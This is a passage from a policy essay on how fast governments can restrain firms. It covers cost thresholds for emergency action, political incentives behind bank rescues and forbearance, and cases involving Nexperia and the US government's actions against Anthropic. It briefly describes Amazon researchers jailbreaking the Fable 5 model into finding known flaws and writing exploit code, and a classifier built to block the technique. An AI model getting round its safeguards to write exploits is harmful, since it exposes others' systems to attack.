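That may slow some fines, but the older route was also slow. The SEC began its case against Jarkesy in 2013 and issued its final order in 2020. The delay may be longer at agencies that have no legal power to seek fines in court, because they might need Congress to change the law before they could impose any.

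Neither *Jarkesy* nor *Axon* overturned the cases that let officials act before a hearing. *Jarkesy* was about punishing past fraud, while a bank takeover or an order to stop mining is meant to prevent further harm. The two decisions are therefore more likely to delay final rulings and penalties than to stop an emergency restraint from taking effect. *Axon* could still help a firm get an early injunction against an agency whose powers are constitutionally doubtful.

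### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The trade-off in *Mathews* can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose officials suspect that a firm is about to do something dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm that a real threat would cause while they wait for a full trial, and *C* the cost of wrongly halting a harmless firm. Waiting has an expected cost of *pH*, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting at once is better when

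*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

In an invented example, a wrongful halt would cost $1 billion, and waiting for a trial would allow a real threat to do $4 billion of harm. Officials should then act at once if they think the threat is more than 20 percent likely to be real.

Now suppose a court could later make the firm repay $3 billion of that harm. The net harm from waiting falls to $1 billion, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Irreversible harm lowers the threshold because nobody can recover any of the loss. If the irreversible harm were $99 billion, a 1 percent chance would be enough.

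A halt can also be irreversible, as Arthur Andersen's collapse showed. If halting the firm in the first example would destroy it, at a cost of $16 billion, the threshold rises from 20 to 80 percent.

Officials can also hold a hearing that lasts a few days. Suppose the threat is 30 percent likely to be real, with the original costs of $1 billion and $4 billion, and the hearing would wrongly clear 10 percent of dangerous firms and wrongly halt 20 percent of harmless ones. Halting a harmless firm only until the hearing would cost it $50 million. The table compares the expected costs if a real threat would do $100 million or $2 billion of harm before the hearing ended.

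| Choice | Slow-building harm | Fast harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a full trial | $1.20 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Act at once, with no early hearing | $0.70 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Hold a short hearing, then decide | $0.29 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Act at once, then hold a short hearing | $0.29 billion | $0.29 billion |

When harm builds slowly, a short hearing before the state acts is well worth the delay because it prevents most mistakes. When half the harm would happen within days, it is better to act first, and better still if the hearing follows immediately. This combination works because a halt of a few days does the firm little harm. It would lose its advantage against a firm like Andersen, which even a brief accusation could ruin.

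The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* is another attempt to put the *Mathews* factors into numbers. Courts do not openly use such a formula, but some appeals courts come close when they grant an injunction on a weaker case because the plaintiff faces much greater harm than the defendant. Judges disagree about whether *Winter* still allows this.

The calculation's main weakness is that nobody knows *p* or *H*, and the officials who want to act are usually the ones who estimate them. If a power grab could cost $10 trillion and a wrongful halt $10 billion, the threshold is about 0.1 percent, so almost any rumour would justify shutting down a company. An independent check, such as the grand jury in Mallen's case, is most useful when the stakes make the threshold this low.

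### The case for slowness

Officials who act quickly make mistakes. In *Hodel*, one mining company had suffered significant losses from three orders that the government later overturned on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court took the reversals as a sign that the review procedure worked, and said three errors did not amount to a pattern of abuse. That is reasonable for the system as a whole, but the company had still lost the money. A firm that defeats a federal injunction may also have trouble recovering its losses, because the government, unlike most private plaintiffs, does not have to post security for them.

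Retaliation is harder to detect than an honest mistake. The Long Beach shareholders accused officials of ill will in 1946, and the Supreme Court upheld the power to seize the association without deciding whether the accusation was true. Justice Jackson suggested that there might be remedies if supervisors destroyed a bank's credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause", but the bank might be gone before a court could provide one. In 2026, Anthropic also accused the US government of retaliation.

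The power to stop a firm quickly could help someone seize control of the state. A president could use an emergency power to take over a leading AI company, or to close one that refused to cooperate, and claim to be preventing a coup. Requiring the president to cite a statute and defend the action before a judge would then protect the public as well as the company.

Legal scholars have proposed ways to keep some of this protection during an emergency. Rasmussen and Skeel (2017), in *Governmental Intervention in an Economic Crisis*, argue that judges should avoid interfering with a rescue during a crisis but review it once conditions are normal. They want judges to say when officials have departed from the law, even if nobody owes damages, so that the departure does not become a precedent. Zaring suggests that Congress could create a right to very quick judicial review of controversial actions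 such as bailouts. He also favours letting more people sue, because financial firms were unwilling to challenge the government while it was rescuing them.

Rasmussen and Skeel's advice suits rescues better than restraints. A court that reviews a loan five years later can still order somebody to pay, but it cannot revive a company that closed in the first month. Zaring's proposed short deadline would work better for restraints, because officials could stop a firm immediately but would have to defend the decision while the firm could still recover.

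## What voters and officials reward

Officials who have the power to stop a firm quickly may still choose not to use it, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did in 2022. A common explanation is that politics rewards officials for rescuing firms and punishes them for restraining them. This combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- A collapse causes immediate, visible losses, while the benefits of restraint are uncertain and spread over many people, so voters give more credit for a rescue.
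- Officials get the blame for a collapse on their watch but seldom for harm that builds slowly.
- Regulators avoid actions that would expose their own earlier mistakes.
- Firms cooperate with a rescue and fight a restraint.

### Disaster relief and disaster prevention

The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. It looked at changes within each county and adjusted for disaster damage there.

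Relief spending won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending, such as money for flood defences, won no votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage, with a margin of error from about $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness.

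The result is hard to apply to firms because voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole community, had no measurable effect. A guarantee for bank depositors resembles the crop payments, but an $85 billion loan to an insurance company does not. The study therefore suggests that politicians gain from protecting depositors, but it offers little evidence on whether they gain from saving a firm.

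Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about disaster prevention. In their 2021 survey of about 2,900 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

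People risk nothing when they answer questions about imaginary governors, but real votes suggest the same preference. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention on general election ballots. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots.

Both studies could be right. The survey told people what each governor had spent, while real voters rarely hear about a flood a levee prevented. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of publicity explains why prevention wins so few votes. If so, restraining a famous company should win more votes than building a levee, because a lawsuit against Google makes the news, although voters still cannot see the harm it prevents.

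### Elections and failing banks

Elections offer a way to test whether politicians delay action that could embarrass them. In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç (2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one. The pattern held after Brown and Dinç adjusted for the state of the economy and each bank's finances.

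The United States shows a similar pattern. Liu and Ngo (2014) found that banks were about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The drop was twice as large where the governor also controlled both houses of the state legislature.

Fewer banks might fail before elections simply because politicians stimulate the economy then. Del Angel and Richardson (2022), in *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, found a way to separate the two explanations. In the early twentieth century, most states transferred decisions about closing failed banks from judges to officials the governor could dismiss. States did this at different times, and the change did not affect nationally chartered banks, which answered to a federal regulator.

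Del Angel and Richardson studied records from 1902 to 1929 and found that bank closures fell during governors' campaigns only where the governor's officials decided whether to close the bank. Closures of nationally chartered banks did not fall, though these banks operated in the same states and the same economy. The researchers estimate that officials stopped closures altogether in about a third of the campaigns in which they had the chance. This is the strongest evidence of political delay, though it predates federal deposit insurance.

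It also complicates the case against slow courts. Judges did not postpone closures to suit the governor, so moving a decision from a court to a political appointee may speed it up in general but delay it when the news is politically inconvenient. The issue is current because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, that the president could dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance agency at will.

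Evidence from Russia is less clear. SUERF's *Less bank failures before presidential elections in Russia* reports mixed overall evidence that political cycles affected bank failures there.

German savings banks provide stronger evidence against the idea that politicians gain from rescues. When one of these banks gets into trouble, either local politicians or a regional association of savings banks can support it. Behn, Haselmann and colleagues (2014) examined 148 such cases in *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts*. Politicians were about 30 percent less likely to put public money into a bank in the year before an election than in the years after one. Strong competition for votes reduced the chance of a rescue by 15 percent.

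In a later version of the paper, the researchers found that the banks' troubles did not follow the election calendar, so the politicians seem to have caused the delay. They also found that banks rescued by local politicians restructured less.

If voters rewarded rescues, politicians should have carried out more of them just before elections. The German and emerging-market results are easier to reconcile if politicians avoid any action that would reveal a problem, whether it helps the bank or closes it. They can no longer avoid acting once depositors are queuing for their money, so the same politician may ignore a weak bank for a year and then rescue it in a weekend.

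### Regulators who protect their reputations

Regulators have careers to protect, even though most never face voters. *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, 1993) models a regulator whose skill at monitoring banks is uncertain. Closing a bank makes the public doubt that skill, because a good monitor would probably have kept the bank out of trouble. A regulator who wants to look competent therefore keeps weak banks open longer than taxpayers would want, a practice known as forbearance.

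Boot and Thakor returned to the subject in *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014). They point out that this conflict of interest is harder to keep in check now that regulators have more ways to deal with a troubled bank.

Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, agree that closing a bank can damage the regulator's reputation but argue that letting a troubled bank stay open sometimes serves the public. Depositors cannot inspect banks themselves, so they rely on the regulator to keep out bad ones. If one bank fails, they may lose faith in the regulator and withdraw money from sound banks too.

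In this model, the right policy depends on how much depositors trust the regulator. A highly trusted regulator can close a weak bank without frightening depositors. A very poor regulator should not prop up weak banks, because the banks it approves are not worth saving. When trust is moderate, quietly supporting a weak bank can do more good than harm. Morrison and White note that depositors ran on Northern Rock after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it, but not on HBOS and RBS, which received secret loans. The three banks differed in other ways, so the comparison only illustrates the theory.

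Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of forbearance they are seeing. SVB's supervisors hesitated to overturn their predecessors' recent rating. Boot and Thakor's model could explain this, but so could ordinary caution about contradicting colleagues without enough evidence.

Prosecutors have reputations to protect as well. Zaring reports that federal prosecutors became very reluctant to charge financiers over how they treated customers after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge fund managers in 2009. By contrast, courts convicted more than a thousand financial executives after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American mortgage lenders failed. The public was presumably angry both times, so anger alone does not make officials prosecute.

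### The bailout vote of September 2008

On 20 September 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets from financial firms. Senator Barbara Boxer's office received nearly 17,000 emails about the bailout, almost all against it, according to a news report that Casey and Posner cite. Poll results depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a Pew poll, 57 percent approved of investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure. In a Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg poll, 55 percent said it was not the government's responsibility to bail out private companies with taxpayers' money.

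The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Nate Silver, an election analyst, counted 38 members in close re-election races, and only eight of them voted for it. The other members split almost evenly, with 197 for and 198 against. Members in close races evidently did not expect voters to reward them for rescuing banks.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by almost 9 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House approved it two days later by 263 votes to 171. The fall in share prices probably changed some minds, but the additions to the bill, including tax cuts and a higher limit on deposit insurance, may have done so too.

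It is less clear that legislators lost their seats because they supported the bailout. Utah's Republicans refused to renominate Senator Robert Bennett in 2010, and delegates at their convention chanted "TARP", the name of the bailout programme. But about 94 percent of the House members who sought re-election in 2008 won, so most of those who had backed the bailout must have kept their seats. Comparing supporters with opponents would probably understate how much a yes vote hurt members' chances, because those who expected voters to punish them for it could vote no.

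The vote also offers some evidence about firms' influence. *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2010) found that members of Congress who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to support the bailout. The money may not have changed their votes, since donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. But the finding does show how a rescue can attract organised supporters, while its opponents, taxpayers, are numerous and poorly organised. When a government tries to restrain a firm, the firm uses its money and lobbyists to resist.

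Some political scientists expected democracies to resist bailouts because voters could punish governments for them. In a draft paper, *Policy Responses to Banking Crises over the Longer Run*, Chwieroth and Walter (2016) found no evidence of this in government responses to banking crises since the mid-1970s. Democracies' bailouts became more extensive over time. They attribute this to more middle-class households owning homes and financial assets whose value depends on large banks. The two trends match, but other things also changed over those decades.

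These households may dislike bailouts in calm years and still want one when their savings are in danger. Casey and Posner note that public preferences about bailouts tend to change over time. Congress passed the 2008 bailout and less than two years later wrote a promise to end bailouts into the opening of the Dodd-Frank Act. Officials who rescue a firm should therefore expect little gratitude. Their stronger motive is probably fear of being blamed for a collapse, which also influenced the British officials who warned against prosecuting HSBC.

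### When restraint is popular

Acting against a large company can win votes. In a 2024 Pew survey, 51 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of technology companies. Most state attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to bring prominent cases. Eleven state attorneys general joined the federal suit against Google two weeks before the 2020 presidential election.

An official can get most of the publicity from a case on the day it is filed. The Justice Department's case against Google has outlasted two changes of administration, and the officials who announced it had left the department long before the trial. Popularity gives politicians a reason to start cases, but little reason to choose narrow ones that will finish quickly.

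The prospect of publicity may not be enough to make officials seek emergency restraints. An official who asks for an immediate halt gets publicity but risks blame if the firm lays off workers or turns out to be innocent. An ordinary lawsuit is safer for the official, because the firm carries on as before and a judge makes the difficult decision years later.

### Do legislatures and courts defer in a crisis?

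How fast a government acts also depends on whether anyone stops the executive. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts cannot manage a modern crisis. Legislators lack the information to write detailed emergency rules and fear being blamed for obstructing a response, so they give the executive broad powers. Judges become involved later and hesitate to overrule officials who know more than they do. Posner and Vermeule think public opinion and elections limit a president more than the law does.

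Much of what happened in 2008 fits this account. Despite the failed vote, Congress passed the bailout 13 days after the Treasury's request. The law was so broad that the Treasury could buy stakes in banks instead of the mortgage assets it had proposed to buy. In December the Senate blocked a separate rescue for carmakers, and eight days later President George W. Bush announced that he would lend them money from the bank bailout.

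Critics can reply that this deference is selective. Congress insisted on judicial review, and the House was willing to reject the bill while markets were falling. The courts' silence about the rescues is weak evidence that judges would have deferred. As Zaring notes, judges have to wait for somebody to sue, and the rescued firms did not want to. When car dealers sued over franchises they had lost in the carmakers' rescue, a court refused to dismiss their claims at the first stage.

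A firm under restraint has good reason to sue, so the steel seizure of 1952 is a better guide than the bailouts. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman during the Korean War. The detention of terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is also a useful guide. In 2004 the Court ruled that detainees at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, more than two years after the first arrived.

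Posner and Vermeule therefore seem more right about the first weeks of a crisis than about the following years. Those weeks may be enough for an emergency restraint. But how long judges wait to intervene depends partly on who brings the case, and a large company can go to court the next day.

### Which incentives would apply to a power grab

Several of these incentives would slow action against a corporate power grab even if no bank or market were in danger. Officials who had praised the company, approved its safety plans or bought its products would have to admit they had misjudged it. Before an election they would have another reason to wait, because if they stopped a plot early, the public would see the damage to the company but might never learn whether the plot had been real. The company would also fight back.

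The incentives that make rescues fast depend heavily on financial panic. A bank run gives officials a deadline, makes the problem impossible to hide and threatens the savings of millions of voters. Morrison and White's argument for quiet forbearance also depends on depositors who might run. A secret power grab would produce none of this pressure. If the company were important enough to the economy, fear of panic would even protect it, because halting the company might cause a collapse that officials would be blamed for.

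Legislators and judges defer to the executive only when there is a visible emergency, but it doesn't have to be a financial one. A company's open attempt to seize power would probably qualify, so they might let the president act first, which would help only if the president wanted to stop the company.

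## Firms restrained within days: Nexperia and Anthropic

Governments sometimes restrain firms within days, as three recent cases show. In the autumn of 2025, a Dutch minister and an Amsterdam court took control of the chipmaker Nexperia away from its Chinese owner in two days. In February 2026, the Pentagon cut Anthropic off as a security risk three days after giving it an ultimatum. In June, the US Commerce Department got the company to switch off its two newest AI models in a single evening. These cases were picked for their speed, so they can't show how often governments act this fast, but they illustrate what makes it possible and what tends to go wrong.

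### Nexperia: an emergency goods law and a quick court

Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, but the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019 through a holding company, Yuching. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. The law, which dates from the country's post-war reconstruction in 1952, lets ministers issue orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025).

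According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, Karremans believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. Zhang is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. The minister barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for one year, but its factories could keep running. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), which made the order public 12 days later, he could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business.

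The order left Zhang in his job, but some of his fellow board members wanted him removed. On 1 October they petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run. The law firm CMS reports that the chamber suspended Zhang the same day, appointed an independent director and put Yuching's shares under an administrator. Further rulings followed on 7, 8 and 13 October. Nexperia's finance chief became acting chief executive, according to Evertiq (2025), an electronics news site.

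The court could move this fast partly because it needed only well-founded reasons to doubt how the company was being run. It did not have to decide whether Zhang had done anything wrong, and the measures were temporary. The request also came from inside the company, so the judges heard from people who had watched Zhang at work.

The minister's order and the court case were probably not entirely separate, although Dutch officials describe them that way. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) denied any responsibility for Zhang's suspension, and the court said the order had played no part in its decision. But the board members filed their petition the day after the order, and one of the court's concerns was that Nexperia had stopped honouring agreements with the economy ministry. Those agreements also suggest that officials had been uneasy about the company for some time before September.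 The time to effect was therefore longer than two days if counted from the first official alarm, though nobody has published a date for that alarm.

### China's response

China retaliated on 4 October by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The minister had used a law meant to keep chips available, but within a week Nexperia's customers had trouble getting them.

On 19 November, after 50 days, Karremans suspended his order. He cited constructive meetings with Chinese officials and the steps they had taken to restore the supply of chips. The Dutch government still maintained that Zhang's actions had threatened the company, so China's hold over the chip supply seems to be why he suspended the order. Nexperia must still tell the ministry if it transfers production resources or knowledge between its sites.

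At a hearing in January 2026, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech argued that the Dutch government had blindsided Nexperia, and presented Zhang as a businessman steering it through geopolitical trouble (DLN News (2026)). On 11 February, the court ordered an investigation, which it warned could take more than six months, and left its earlier measures in place, including Zhang's suspension. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* lists the judges' reasons for doubting the company's management. Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and there were signs that Zhang had changed its strategy in anticipation of sanctions, without consulting colleagues, and had restricted the powers of European managers.

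Yuching still owns its shares, but the administrator votes with all except one of them. The court left that one under Yuching's control so that the company could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

Wingtech has since fought back in Chinese courts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Wingtech also asked the court to have the Dutch investigation called off or, failing that, to give it all of Nexperia's shares for free.

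On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop those two demands within seven days. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, most of its obligations under the ruling carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal in the Netherlands and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

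The court-appointed officials who now run Nexperia admit that Wingtech controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. They are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply. The restraint took effect in Nijmegen within a day, but 14 months later it has still not taken effect in the Chinese factories.

The restraint may also prove less temporary than it looked. The officials are asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

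### The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

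Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to comply but objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

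Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. A US agency making a general rule must normally publish a draft and consider public comments, which can take months. An is-informed letter avoids that process because it applies existing export regulations to a single company, and it binds the company on receipt. Exporting without a required licence can be a crime.

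According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it announced a broader restriction. With Anthropic's letter, Commerce used export controls to limit access to an AI model for the first time, and it required a licence for foreigners everywhere instead of for named customers in one country. The department keeps these letters confidential, but Bloomberg published Anthropic's on 16 June.

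### Is using a model an export?

The department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second provision could justify shutting out a user in Canada or an Anthropic engineer from France.

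The larger difficulty is that export law covers exports, and someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad does not receive a copy of it. They send prompts to servers running the model and get answers back. Sending someone the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, would be the clearest export, but a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.

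US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

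In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about existing law.

In one of the two main arguments on the government's side, Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. The weakness of this argument is that Commerce's letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone build.

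The government could also argue that access leaks some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code. Export rules still do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so the mere possibility of distillation seems a weak basis for treating access to a model as one.

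Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, and more plausible than the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. The objections about remote access still look serious, because Commerce would have had to explain why it was abandoning its published position.

No judge ruled on them. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 in its litigation software and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that one of Legion's lawyers complained that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

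### Two accounts of the security flaw

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They disagree about how dangerous this was.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials reluctantly used export controls after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting continued sales of a consumer product ahead of safety.

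Anthropic called the problem narrow. Its first statement described a technique that led Fable 5 to find a few minor software flaws, all previously known. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

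Anthropic's account is easier to check because it named the models it had compared. Commerce gave no technical details in its letter, and Anthropic says the government had offered only verbal evidence when the order arrived. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, but if a model as weak as Haiku 4.5 could do the same, withdrawing Fable 5 would not have denied attackers much. The government's best reply would be that a jailbreak that exposes one minor ability might lead to others. Anthropic says nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected somebody eventually would.

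The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June Commerce again allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

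Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

This outcome fits a real safety concern, since the order ended once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. It also fits an attempt to gain influence over the company, because Anthropic promised much more than fixing one jailbreak. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which would be odd if those abilities were the concern.

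The order may have made other companies more cooperative. On the day Commerce eased it, another AI developer announced that it would first release its new models only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to, without sending a letter.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

The earlier action against Anthropic began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon had been using Claude under a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

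The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

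At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and several other agencies followed within a week. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

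On 2 March, three days after the restraint took effect, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote a four-page memo about the risk it was meant to address. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Judge Rita Lin found no sign in the government's records that the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before Michael's memo.

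Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, which Congress drafted in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

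| Date in 2026 | San Francisco court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | | Court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules the government's actions unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

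Lin granted the injunction quickly, in 17 days, but it gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The second designation remained in force, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban stood regardless, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

### What the two courts decided

In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic,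 largely because of how the company had behaved in the press.

The government's own conduct weakened its case further. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth talked about designating it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here". By April, officials were talking with Anthropic about using its Mythos model.

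Lin also found that Hegseth had not followed the law's procedures. The law required Hegseth to conclude in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available. He did so, but nothing in the records showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon regulations also required the under secretary for intelligence to complete a risk assessment before a designation. The government conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless, and Lin rejected that argument.

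The judge held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, because officials had not shown any urgency that justified skipping this step. The six-month phase-out makes an emergency hard to believe. The Pentagon could answer that removing software from classified systems takes time, but if the government could keep using Claude for six months, it could probably have waited a few days for a reply.

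Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic exceeded what the law allowed. The statute covers equipment for sensitive military systems and does not let the secretary control what other agencies buy. Lin did not accept every claim, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier, as MeriTalk reported.

The D.C. Circuit came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the other designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The court delayed the ruling's effect while Anthropic considered a further appeal.

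The two decisions do not formally conflict, because they concern different statutes. But both courts examined much the same events and relied on the same memo, so they mainly disagree about how far judges should defer to the Pentagon on security. Lin's ruling is more convincing about motive, since Trump and Hegseth explained their motives publicly on 27 February. The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that courts can uphold an action under a broad enough law even when another judge has found that officials took it to punish a critic.

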